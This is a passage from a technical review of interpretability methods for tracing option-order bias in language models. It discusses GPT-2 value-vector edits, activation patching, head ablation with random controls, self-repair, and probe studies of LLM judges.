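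A value vector is fixed in the model's weights, so it promotes the same tokens whatever the prompt contains. Only its coefficient can change with the order of the options. To show that a value vector contributes to an order effect, one must show that its coefficient changes when the options are reordered.

The four-prompt design that crosses order with labels can separate label bias from an order effect in each component, because the position and label formulas apply to each attribution term as well as to the total. Suppose a vector adds 0.9 in Microsoft's favour whenever Microsoft is labelled "A", and −0.9 whenever it is labelled "B". An ordinary swap changes order and label together, so half the difference is 0.9 and the vector looks like a source of primacy. With all four prompts, its label term is 0.9 and its position term is zero.

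One vector in GPT-2 Medium is a better candidate for being linked to position because it promotes "first", "1", "Firstly" and "begin". However, it met the selection criteria in only 38.2% of cases. Even this vector could respond to the label, since "A" is the first letter of the alphabet.

Other studies have varied the labels and found a larger role for position. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models lists of up to 160 candidates and found that most models concentrated their choices near the front. The tendency persisted when the index numbers ran in reverse, so a preference for low numbers could not explain it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* found that the bias on legal questions followed mainly position and secondarily the label. A label preference in GPT-2 is therefore poor evidence about newer models, though these results don't show that GPT-2 behaves the same way as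 the models in these studies.

### What the edit to GPT-2 demonstrates

Li and Gao tested their explanation by changing one value vector at a time:

$$\mathbf{v}\leftarrow\mathbf{v}-\lambda_1\,\mathbf{w}_{A}+\lambda_2\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{correct}},\qquad \lambda_1=1,\ \lambda_2=8$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_A$ is the output-matrix vector for "A", and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{correct}}$ is the one for the correct choice, which is "B", "C", "D" or "E". The table gives the edited models' accuracy, in percent, on the questions that Li and Gao used to find the vectors. Accuracy on these questions was zero before the edit, because the set contained only questions that the models had wrongly answered with "A".

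| Model, layer, vector | Recipient | Object order | End year | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 9, 1853 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Small, 9, 2859 | 44.6 | 100.0 | 58.8 | 93.7 | 60.1 |
| Medium, 20, 3713 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 30.6 | 56.8 | 26.9 |
| Large, 34, 1541 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.7 |
| XL, 44, 4967 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 94.8 |
| XL, 38, 4191 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 96.5 |

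It is suspicious that a 124-million-parameter model answers all of these science questions correctly. The same model averaged only 46.7% across the datasets when the prompt included a worked example. In the formula, the edit adds eight times the output direction of the correct letter, so it appears to give the model the answer.

These near-perfect scores only make sense if the added letter changed with the correct answer. A single edit for all questions would directly favour the same letter every time. Correct answers are split roughly evenly between "B", "C" and "D", so always choosing one of them would score about a third on ARC. If the edit instead promoted all the letters other than "A" equally, GPT-2 Small would have to rank the correct one highest by itself on every question.

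Li and Gao also evaluated the edits on held-out questions, with similar results, and state that they did so without access to the correct answers. They don't explain how they selected the letter without those answers, and the argument about a single edit applies here too. The held-out figures also conflict with the appendix, which lists three held-out questions on the order of objects for GPT-2 XL. The paper reports accuracies such as 38.5% on that set, which is impossible with three questions.

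Further evidence comes from weakening the added direction while still subtracting the same amount of "A". For the main vector in GPT-2 Small, this lowered accuracy on the ARC questions as follows.

| $\lambda_2$ | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 100.0 | 98.7 | 93.0 | 63.9 | 16.8 | 1.3 |

Accuracy fell almost to zero when the push towards the correct letter became weak. If removing the push towards "A" had uncovered the model's own knowledge, accuracy should have stayed at or above the 33% expected from guessing among the other three letters.

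A successful edit does not identify the source of the bias either. Another vector in GPT-2 Small, number 788 in layer 9, mainly promotes words such as "and", "in", "to" and "or", and met the selection criteria only half the time. Yet editing it with $\lambda_2=4$ produced 97.8% accuracy on ARC, compared with 63.9% for editing the main vector. Any vector with a large coefficient at the last token can carry an added letter into the output, whether or not it originally favoured "A".

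The test of attention heads has the same flaw of requiring the correct answer, because Li and Gao swapped a head's attention to "A" with its attention to the correct letter. For head 12 in layer 18 of GPT-2 Medium, this gave 92.5% accuracy on the two-option recipient task, where "B" was always correct, and 24.3% on ARC. Swapping attention in the other selected heads had little effect, apart from modest gains on object order for the two in GPT-2 XL. Li and Gao conclude that MLPs matter more than heads for this bias, but the accuracies from the two edits are not comparable. The attention swap only redistributed weight within one head, while the MLP edit added a new vector of arbitrary strength.

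The edits also made the models slightly worse at predicting other text. On the WikiText-2 dataset, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 31.2 to 33.5 for GPT-2 Small and from 19.1 to 20.1 for GPT-2 XL. This text has no correct letter for the edit to add, and the paper does not specify which letter was used instead.

The smallest $\lambda_2$ in the paper is 2. A cleaner test would set $\lambda_2$ to zero, so that the edit only removed the "A" direction, and measure how often the model still chose "A". Repeating the test with "B" listed above "A" would show whether the vector affects the choice of the letter, the choice of the first option, or both.

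## Finding where order takes effect with activation patching

Activation patching can detect components that direct logit attribution misses, such as an early head that only marks which company came first. After the investigator copies an activation from one run into another, the model finishes the computation, so the change in the output includes the activation's effects through every indirect route to the answer.

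### Copying an activation from one order to the other

For the investment question, the procedure is:

1. Run the prompt with Microsoft first, save the activations and record the logit difference $d_1$ (Microsoft over Nvidia).
2. Run the prompt with Nvidia first and record $d_2$, again as Microsoft over Nvidia.
3. Run the Nvidia-first prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart from the Microsoft-first run. Record the new logit difference, $d_{\text{patched}}$.
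4. Repeat for every layer, position or component of interest, and for many pairs of companies.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs. This gives the recovery:

$$R=\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_2}{d_1-d_2}$$

In the running example, the logit difference is 1.8 with Microsoft first and −0.6 with Nvidia first. Suppose copying one activation from the Microsoft-first run into the Nvidia-first run raises the difference from −0.6 to 1.2. The recovery is then $(1.2-(-0.6))/(1.8-(-0.6))=1.8/2.4=0.75$. A recovery of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it had the same effect as swapping the companies in the prompt.

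The denominator is twice the position term, so recovery measures how much of the order effect the patch reproduces. Recovery becomes unreliable when the position term is small. If the two runs differ by only 0.1, a stray change of 0.3 gives a recovery of 3. Summing the numerators and denominators across pairs before dividing is safer. Pairs that show primacy and pairs that show recency need separate totals, because their gaps have opposite signs and would cancel.

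When we patch the residual stream at the last token, recovery is 0 before the first layer, because the last token is the same in both prompts. It is 1 after the final layer, because the answer depends only on the residual stream at that token. We know these two values in advance, so they are a good check on the code. The patching results show the depth at which recovery rises from 0 to 1.

### What to copy, and in which direction

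*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller parts of the model. The residual stream after a layer contains everything added up to that point, so high recovery there shows that order information has arrived, but not which layer supplied it. Copying only a layer's attention output or MLP output isolates what that layer contributes. Copying single heads is more precise, but a model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs 1,024 patched runs for each pair of companies. Path patching lets the copied activation reach only one later component, so it could show, for example, whether a head that marks the first-listed company affects the answer through a particular head that copies tickers.

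Some studies copy activations from several neighbouring layers at once, which can exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. When Zhang and Nanda restored groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL, the peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They advise trying single layers first and attributing any group result to the whole group.

Token position also matters. Patches at the last token show when order information reaches the position where the model answers. Wong and colleagues warn that these patches can miss a decision the model has already made at an earlier position. Patches at the option tokens can detect such a decision, but they raise a matching problem, discussed below.

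Patching can also be done in either direction. Most studies have a "clean" prompt that produces the behaviour of interest and a "corrupted" one that doesn't. Copying an activation from clean to corrupted tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from corrupted to clean tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. Suppose Microsoft gets its boost only when its tokens carry a "listed first" mark and the last token carries a matching signal. Copying just one of these into the Nvidia-first run doesn't restore the boost, but overwriting either one in the Microsoft-first run removes it. If instead two heads copy the ticker and one is enough, copying either head's output into the Nvidia-first run restores the boost, but overwriting just one in the Microsoft-first run has no effect. Neither order of the companies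 is the clean one, so an investigator should patch in both directions.

Redundant heads may also stay inactive until another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backup components made up for about 70% of the original's contribution. A head that normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference would then appear to add only 0.3.

### What can distort the recovery score

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability because probability can't fall below zero, so it may miss components that work against an answer. For example, one head in GPT-2 Small lowers the score of the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. The correct name's average probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by at most 0.03, too little for the head to stand out from the others. The head did stand out when they used the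 logit difference. Order effects can also involve opposing components, such as those with a combined position term of −0.2 in the running example.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch can improve the logit difference simply by damaging the model. Suppose a patch removes any preference between the tickers, leaving a logit difference of 0. In the Nvidia-first run, the change from −0.6 to 0 counts as a recovery of 0.25. In the other direction, the change from 1.8 to 0 counts as 0.75, the same score as the successful patch above, although this patch has transferred no information about order. A patch that removes the preference always scores 0.5 when averaged over both directions.

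Looking at the two tickers' logits separately helps detect this. Another safeguard is to count a changed answer only if the two possible answers together keep at least 30% of the probability, as *Test, then Route* (2026) does when it patches the last token to study how models follow conditional rules.

Some studies create the corrupted run by adding random noise to the token embeddings. Zhang and Nanda found that this can disrupt the mechanism under study. In GPT-2 Small, restoring one group of heads gave a recovery of 1.04 when they corrupted the prompt by replacing a name, but only 0.49 when they used noise. Studying an order effect requires no artificial corruption, since both orders are ordinary prompts.

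### Matching options by slot or by content

In a typical patching experiment, the two prompts differ by a word and otherwise line up. Swapping the order of the options puts different companies at the same position. An investigator can then match activations by slot, copying from the first-listed name in one prompt to the first-listed name in the other, or by content, copying from Microsoft to Microsoft wherever it appears. These patches test different things, and their results already differ before the first layer.

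| Vectors copied from the Microsoft-first run | Recovery before the first layer | What a high recovery in later layers suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Both names, matched by slot | 1 | The answer still depends on what the name positions hold |
| Both names, matched by content | 0 | The names' vectors have picked up order information that affects the answer |
| Last token | 0 | Order information has reached the last token |

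Slot matching before the first layer is equivalent to changing "Nvidia, Microsoft" to "Microsoft, Nvidia" in the prompt, so it recovers the whole effect, whatever its cause. Recovery falls in later layers because attention has already copied information from the original names to other positions. Plotting recovery by layer therefore shows when information leaves the name positions, but not much about why order matters. Slot matching also requires names with the same number of tokens, or a rule such as copying only the last token of each name.

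Content matching tests for order information more directly. Before the first layer, Microsoft's vector is the same in both runs, at least in models with rotary encoding. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token, so patching the name's vector also copies its old position. If recovery rises in later layers, the vectors at the names have acquired information that depends on order and affects the choice. If recovery there stays near zero but rises at the last token, order must affect the choice some other way, for example through a head that weights the two names by their distance.

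The causal mask lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens, so a moved vector still reflects what came before it in its original prompt. Microsoft's vector from the Microsoft-first run contains nothing about Nvidia, but the vector it replaces may contain a comparison with Nvidia. Nvidia's vector from the same run was computed with access to Microsoft, and the patch places it at the start of a prompt where Microsoft comes later, a state no ordinary prompt could produce. A content-matched patch therefore changes both the information about a company's position and the information available for comparison. Patching one company at a time shows which company's vector affects the choice, but it doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

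Wong and colleagues tried both kinds of matching at the line breaks after lettered options. The table shows their results for copying whole residual vectors when two options had swapped places but the letters had stayed in order. Each figure is the share of the drop in the original letter's logit that the patch restored.

| Matching | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| By content | 0.70 | 0.71 |
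| By slot | 0.18 | 0.91 |

A researcher who used only content matching would see no difference between the two models, while one who used only slot matching would find the line breaks nearly irrelevant in Llama and decisive in Qwen. Wong and colleagues suggest that in Llama, a whole vector conflicts with its surroundings when it is placed next to different option text. After the content-matched patch, the text stood under a new letter, yet the model's score for the old letter largely returned, which suggests that the vectors still carried information about their old letter or slot. However, the measure uses only one letter's logit, so a patch that raised the logits of all the letters equally would also score well.

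*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) draws the same distinction for attention patterns. It swaps blocks of a prompt and checks whether each head's attention stays with the slot or follows the content. In Gemma 2 2B, attention tended to stay with the slot in early-layer heads and follow the content in late-layer heads.

### When the last token holds a pointer

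The last token may hold a pointer to a place in the list, such as "first-listed company", before it holds a ticker. If a model picks the first-listed company in both orders, this pointer causes the order effect, but patching between the orders can miss it. The pointer is the same in both runs, so copying it changes nothing. Recovery rises only in later layers, after an attention head has used the pointer to retrieve a ticker.

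If the model instead picks Microsoft in both orders, the pointers differ between the two runs. Copying "first-listed" into the Nvidia-first run pushes the answer towards Nvidia and makes recovery negative. A dip below zero before the rise is therefore a sign of a pointer, though averaging over many pairs can hide the dip.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses this effect to separate two steps in a retrieval task. Each prompt lists two entities with their attributes, then repeats one entity, and the model must supply its attribute. If the two runs differ in the order of the pairs, the correct answer is the same in both, so patching a head that carries the slot makes the model give the wrong attribute. If only the attributes are swapped between runs, the correct answer changes, and patching a head that carries the attribute itself transfers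 the answer from the other run. The study traced the slot step mainly to two heads in the first layer.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of pointer with one patch. Suppose the prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The patch replaces the last token's vector with the one from another prompt, where Ann comes second, loves pie, and is the subject of the question. The patched model answers "jam" if that vector points to the second slot, "ale" if it points to Ann, and "pie" if it points to pie.

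In lists of 20 groups, each with three linked items instead of two, Gemma 2 2B relied on slot pointers at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, slot pointers explained only about 20% of its answers. The mixture of pointers was similar across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. These questions have correct answers, so they don't measure preferences. But a list of two options has no middle, so order effects in pairwise choices could plausibly arise through slot pointers.

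The same idea works for investment questions if the two prompts name different companies. We can copy the last token's vector from a prompt where the model picks the first-listed company into a prompt about another pair, where it picks the second. If the answer then changes to the first company in that pair, the copied vector carries the chosen position in the list rather than the company's name.

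### How Olmo, Llama and Qwen settle on a letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues used last-token patching to find where models select the letter of the correct option. They tested Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on three sets of four-option questions. One set was their own task of copying a colour from the prompt. The other two were samples of 1,000 questions each from MMLU and HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a text. They put the correct option in each position in turn, and labelled the options A to D, with unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, or 1 to 4.

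For each patch, they took two versions of a question with the correct option in different positions, for example under "A" in one and "B" in the other. They copied the last token's residual vector from the second version into the first, one layer at a time, and recorded the scores of all four letters. They used only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions.

In Olmo, which has 32 layers, patches before layer 24 generally left the answer unchanged. From layer 24 on, they switched the answer to the letter that was correct in the other version. The same layer was decisive for the colour task and for HellaSwag, though layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect on HellaSwag. When Wiegreffe and colleagues patched the attention and MLP outputs separately, they traced the switch at layer 24 to attention, and then to a single head.

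The patch at layer 24 could already change the answer, but the logit lens showed the correct letter's score rising most at layers 26 and 29. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between the chosen letter's score and the others, while the MLPs mostly raised all four scores together. Only one to four attention heads per layer had a noticeable direct effect on any letter's score, and some of them favoured particular letters.

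When the options were labelled with the unusual letters Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, although the prompt didn't contain those labels. They switched to the letters in the prompt only at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. The models didn't start with A, B, C and D when the labels were numbers.

When Wiegreffe and colleagues patched between a lettered and a numbered version of the same question, keeping the correct option in the same position, the decisive layer in Olmo was 29 instead of 24. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the correct option, and layer 29 the symbol at that position. If so, an order effect could arise at layer 24 and a label bias at layer 29, but they didn't test either possibility.

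Qwen also showed a fairly strong preference for "A" at layer 20 of 28. From layer 22 on, the pattern was similar for all four letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the early preference may reflect how common the token "A" is in text. Because "A" always came first, the preference could equally be an early form of primacy.

These experiments explain how a model reaches the correct letter wherever the correct option stands. They do not locate an order effect, because a model without one would also need to change its letter when the correct option moves. In the lettered version of the running example, the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" is 1.8 with Microsoft first and 0.6 with Nvidia first. The difference between the runs, 1.2, is twice the content term, because the position and label terms favour the same letter in both runs and cancel out.

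To trace the position term on lettered questions, each option must keep its letter when the order changes. In the four-prompt design, Microsoft is labeled "A" in two prompts. The logit difference is 1.8 when it is listed first and 1.2 when it is listed second, and the gap of 0.6 is twice the position term of 0.3. Patching between these two prompts isolates the effect of order.

### Correct-letter heads in Chinchilla

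*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had earlier examined which heads supply the letter. It analysed Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, on six MMLU topics. Chinchilla scored 68% on the full benchmark when it answered with letters, while its 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, close to chance.

They first used direct logit attribution to find that 32 heads and 13 MLPs, out of more than 5,000 heads and MLPs, supplied 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct letter. They then patched activations from one question into another with a different correct letter. Patching all 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance.

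When Lieberum and colleagues patched the components one at a time, the effects matched the attribution scores only loosely. The two components with the highest scores had much smaller effects under patching, while head 18 in layer 24 had a far larger effect than its score suggested. They found that this head moves information from the text of the correct option to the last token. Other heads, which they named correct-letter heads, depend on that information to find the right letter and copy it to the output.

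The correct-letter heads seem to find the letter partly by its position in the list. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions, which preserved performance on ordinary questions. When they replaced the labels A to D with random capital letters, this simplified version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The three dimensions evidently captured both a general signal for "$n$th item" and something specific to the usual letters. A distortion in the position signal could produce an order effect, and one in the letter signal could produce label bias.

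The causal mask adds another asymmetry. Each letter comes before its own option, so its vector can't contain information about that option's text, only about earlier options. The vector at "D" could encode whether one of the first three options was correct, while the vector at "A" can't contain information about any option. Lieberum and colleagues did not measure order effects, so we don't know whether this asymmetry biased Chinchilla's choices.

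### Patching the choices that flip

Wiegreffe and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly in both versions. This suits their purpose, but it removes every question where order changed the answer. For instance, the early preference for "A" in Qwen comes from questions where later layers overrode it, because they would have excluded any question where that preference determined the final answer.

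The excluded cases can be numerous. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, four judge models flipped on 32% to 50% of pairs from JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. In the first order tested, the judges chose the better response in 60% to 69% of the pairs they didn't flip on, but in only 47% to 51% of those they did.

Questions answered correctly in both orders are still useful, because order can affect a model's response without changing its answer. *Tampered ML* (2026), which asked models to tell original machine-learning research from versions with planted flaws, found that order often changed both the reported confidence and the length of the reasoning on such items. With logits, patching could also trace the position term on these items. But content outweighs position in these cases, and different components may matter when position determines the answer.

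Two studies of influences other than option order apply patching only to questions where the model's answer changed. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) kept questions on which a persuasive passage had moved the model from the correct option to a particular wrong one. They then replaced each component's output with its output from the run without persuasion, and found that a few middle-layer heads had most of the effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which adds misleading cues to questions, defines recovery as the share of changed answers that a patch reverses. Random sets of eight heads reversed only 2% to 5% on average, a baseline for judging the selected heads. Both studies keep the options in the same order, so the matching problem doesn't arise.

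To study an order effect, the investigator would select pairs of options for which the model's choice flips when their order is swapped, and patch between the two orders in both directions. Flips towards the first option would be analysed separately from flips towards the second. Selecting flips also selects close comparisons, so a fair control would be pairs that have similarly small content terms but do not flip. Heads chosen on one set of flips need testing on another, because the highest scores in a search over hundreds of heads are partly due to chance.

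## Testing whether particular attention heads cause the order effect

Attribution or patching produces a list of suspected heads, such as the 23 that Dimino and colleagues name in three Qwen2.5 models. To confirm that one of them is a position head, an investigator has to compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing random heads. The position term can also shrink for other reasons, and most of the work goes into ruling them out.

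### Removing a head in both orders

In the running example, direct logit attribution assigned head a 0.7 of the total position term of 1.2. We can test that figure by ablation, which means replacing the head's output, for instance with zeros, and recomputing the rest of the model. Suppose Microsoft's logit minus Nvidia's is then 1.3 with Microsoft first and −0.3 with Microsoft second. The table compares this result with the prediction from attribution and with two other invented ablations.

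| | Microsoft first | Microsoft second | Content | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Without head a, as attribution predicts | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Without head a, as measured | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Without a head that always supports Microsoft | 1.3 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| After damage that halves every preference | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

When Microsoft is listed first, removing either head a or the head that always supports Microsoft lowers the logit difference from 1.8 to 1.3, so we can't tell the two heads apart from this prompt alone. When Nvidia is listed first, removing head a moves the difference towards Microsoft, while removing the other head moves it further towards Nvidia.

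The last row shows why the content term needs checking too. The damage lowers the position term by 0.6, more than removing head a does, but the position term is still twice the content term, so the choice flips as before. A drop in the position term is evidence about order only if it is a larger share than the drop in the content term. For head a, the position term falls by 33% and the content term by 17%.

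The choice still flips without head a, because 0.8 exceeds 0.5, so counting only flips would miss the head's effect on this pair.

The result also depends on the tokens at which the investigator removes the head. Removing it at the last token tests only what it contributes to the answer from that position. A head that marks which company came first does so at the company names, so the investigator has to remove it there as well.

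### Why the drop differs from the attribution score

*Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that produce the next item in a sequence, distinguishes three effects of removing a head. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter replaces the head's output only after all other components have run. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter gives later components the replacement but restores the original output at the end. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Head a has a direct effect of −0.7 on the position term and a total effect of −0.4, so later components offset 0.3 of the direct effect.

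Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this compensation self-repair. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. For many heads in later layers, this changed the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect. The repair was usually incomplete, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. Because the repair also varied greatly from token to token, testing a head on a single pair of companies is unreliable.

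Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to the final normalisation. Its effect on a position term is smaller. If the normalisation factor shrank by 5%, the predicted 0.5 would rise to about 0.53, still far from the measured 0.8, so most of the compensation in the example must come from later heads and MLPs.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some of those components, which they call counterweights, oppose the head even while it is intact, in proportion to its signal. Removing the signal then also removes the opposition, without any component having to switch on in response to the loss. In the attribution table for the running example, the components other than heads a and b and the MLPs had a combined position term of −0.2. If that opposition depended on head a, removing the head could turn −0.2 into 0.1, which would account for the whole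 0.3.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this idea on true and false statements in four instruction-tuned models. They varied the signal in one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict, and measured how the contributions of later components changed. In 68 of 81 cases, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 Small, on sentences with two names, seven of the ten heads they could test showed the same pattern, all as counterweights. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely. These linear relationships are averages over prompts, so they don't yet explain why repair varies so much between individual prompts.

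Backup heads can also make an ablation understate a head's role. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone placed a backup above another head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Removing the three primary heads first, then ranking the rest by how much their effects grew, raised this to 94%. So after removing head a, it is worth screening the remaining heads again and testing the suspects as a group.

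### What to put in the head's place

Replacing a head's output with zeros is the simplest option, but it can take the model far from its normal state. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last attention layer on tokens whose logit the head had been raising. The logit sometimes went up, solely because of the normalisation. Replacing the output with the head's average output, or with its output on other text, usually disturbs the model less.

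Ahmad and colleagues treat all these replacements as doses on one scale, which usually land at a point that nobody has chosen. For an order effect, the two orders provide natural reference points. If $\mathbf{a}_1$ is the head's output in the order under test and $\mathbf{a}_2$ its output in the other order, their scale becomes

$$\mathbf{a}(\lambda)=\frac{\mathbf{a}_1+\mathbf{a}_2}{2}+\lambda\,\frac{\mathbf{a}_1-\mathbf{a}_2}{2}$$

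At $\lambda=1$ nothing changes. At $\lambda=-1$ the head gets its output from the other order, which is ordinary activation patching. At $\lambda=0$ it gets the average of the two outputs.

Averaging the head's output over the two orders removes what it adds to the position term and keeps what it adds to the content term. Head a contributed 0.8 in one order and −0.6 in the other, so with the average it contributes 0.1 in both. Zeroing the head removes that 0.1 too. At the last token, the two outputs can be averaged without matching them by slot or content, because both prompts end with the same words. Ahmad and colleagues did not apply their scale to reordered options, so this use of it is untested. A head that matters under several kinds of replacement is a stronger candidate than one that matters only when zeroed.

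### Random heads, new companies and other templates

A control that removes random heads should match the suspected heads in number and layer. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which studies steps of reasoning, does this by removing as many other heads from each layer as it removed suspected heads. The suspected heads in that study were more common in late layers, so drawing random heads from the whole model would have mixed the effect of the heads with the effect of their depth.

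The control also needs many draws. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) compared components involved in judging with random sets of the same size and type. Intact Qwen2.5-14B, for which each set contained only two MLPs, answered 88% of a set of clinical questions correctly. With random MLPs removed, it averaged 63%, with a standard deviation of 31 points over three draws. Given that much variation, comparing with a single draw could have made almost any pair of MLPs look special or harmless.

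Even with a good random control, the heads need a second test on comparisons that were not used to select them. This test should use different companies, not just new pairings of the same ones, because a head that happens to make the model more likely to choose Nvidia would affect every pair that includes Nvidia.

Changing the template tests whether the head responds to order or to one wording, a real concern with the heads that Dimino and colleagues found. Feldhus and colleagues give a reason to vary the answer format as well. They studied why a model acting as a judge can rate two sentences as moderately similar on a five-point scale and yet answer "No" when asked whether they are similar. In five open models, they found that some components in the middle and late layers contributed to both kinds of answer, while others contributed to only one. Of the 17 heads they traced in Gemma-3-12B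 on a grammar task, three were shared, nine were specific to ratings and five to classification.

Feldhus and colleagues tested the shared components by copying the components' activations from a prompt that produced a five-star rating into a yes/no or similar prompt that produced a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this switched at least 99% of verdicts to positive on four of five tasks, although one of those four had few usable pairs. But it switched fewer than 10% in 11 of the 24 combinations of model and task. They conclude that the judgment is usually stable and that the inconsistency arises where the model turns the judgment into a particular format.

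Feldhus and colleagues did not study option order, but their results suggest testing whether removing the same heads reduces the order effect both when the model answers with a ticker and when it answers with a letter. It should do so if the effect arises in components shared by the two formats. If the effect arises in format-specific components, removing a head found with tickers may not reduce it when the model answers with letters. The lettered version again needs the four-prompt design.

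### Position heads in 41 judge models

Mukherjee and Sitaram report the broadest causal evidence on position bias. They intervened in 41 open-weight models that were judging pairs of answers, and ranked attention heads by their effect on the bias. Removing the top-ranked heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing heads selected on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on other benchmarks, so the result is unlikely to be an artifact of how the heads were selected.

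This is good evidence that position heads exist in many models. But about half of the bias remained, which other heads, MLPs or self-repair could explain. Mukherjee and Sitaram describe the heads as a small set without giving their number, and do not say whether the random heads came from the same layers. They also don't report whether the judges' preferences between answers survived the removal. They did make a check of this kind for length bias. Removing a direction in the residual stream that encodes length changed the bias from 0.41 to −0.11, and agreement with human labels stayed the same.

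Attribution scores would have predicted these effects poorly. The rank correlation between a component's attribution score and the effect of removing it was 0.31, and it was below 0.5 in 95% of the judges. Attribution scores peaked at layer 30, while causal effects peaked at layer 18. The main reason for the mismatch is that 82% of the biased effect was indirect, reaching the output through later components. Later components evidently pass on most of the effect in these judges, rather than partly cancelling it as they do for head a in the running example.

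In separate decompositions, more of that indirect effect passed through MLPs (0.63) than through attention (0.39). A search limited to attention heads can therefore find where an order effect enters the computation but miss most of the path by which it affects the answer.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also show that it is useful to test the method itself against a random baseline. An earlier analysis of reward models, which give a single answer a numerical score, had found a correlation of 0.97 between attribution and causal effect. A check with random heads showed that this correlation was an artefact, and the corrected figure was 0.32.

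In a separate experiment, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured how early the verdict forms. At ten depths in each judge, they copied the last token's residual stream from a run with the two answers swapped into the original run. The typical judge's verdict first changed when they patched at 0.58 of the model's depth, but a lens could not read the verdict until 0.91. In a 32-layer model, these depths are roughly layers 19 and 29. In 34 of 39 judges, the patch changed the verdict at an earlier depth than the lens could read it.

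Both depths are approximate, because the estimate for each judge uses only 8 to 12 pairs and a coarse grid. They also describe verdicts in general more than order effects, because even a judge with no order effect has to name a different slot after the swap.

### Decodable, influential and used

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims about information inside a model. Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, causally influential if changing the activations changes the answer, and used if the model relied on it to reach the answer it actually gave. Suppose a probe at the last token can detect whether Microsoft came first, and adding the probe's direction to the residual stream changes the answer. Neither result would establish that the model uses this direction when it answers an ordinary investment question.

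Their own results support the first two claims but do not settle the third. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the more polished answer is often the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. Probes on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after a correction for length and other surface features. The activations evidently contained information that the verdicts did not reflect. The depth at which a patch could change a judge's verdict was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how much the judge's probe improved on its verdicts.

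The probes that predict flips in *Will the Judge Flip?* are a clear example of decodability. The table gives the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen flip higher than a randomly chosen non-flip, so chance is 0.5. The baseline combines the judge's choice, its stated confidence, the logits of its verdict and the lengths of the answers.

| Judge | Baseline, JudgeBench | Probe, JudgeBench | Probe, MT-Bench |
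|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The probes learned only from JudgeBench, so the MT-Bench comparisons were new to them. The baseline needs to include the judge's choice because a verdict for the second answer is more likely to flip if the judge leans towards that answer. When the study compared only cases with the same choice, the probes still beat the baseline by 0.108 to 0.126. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the flips, since on 100 pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47.

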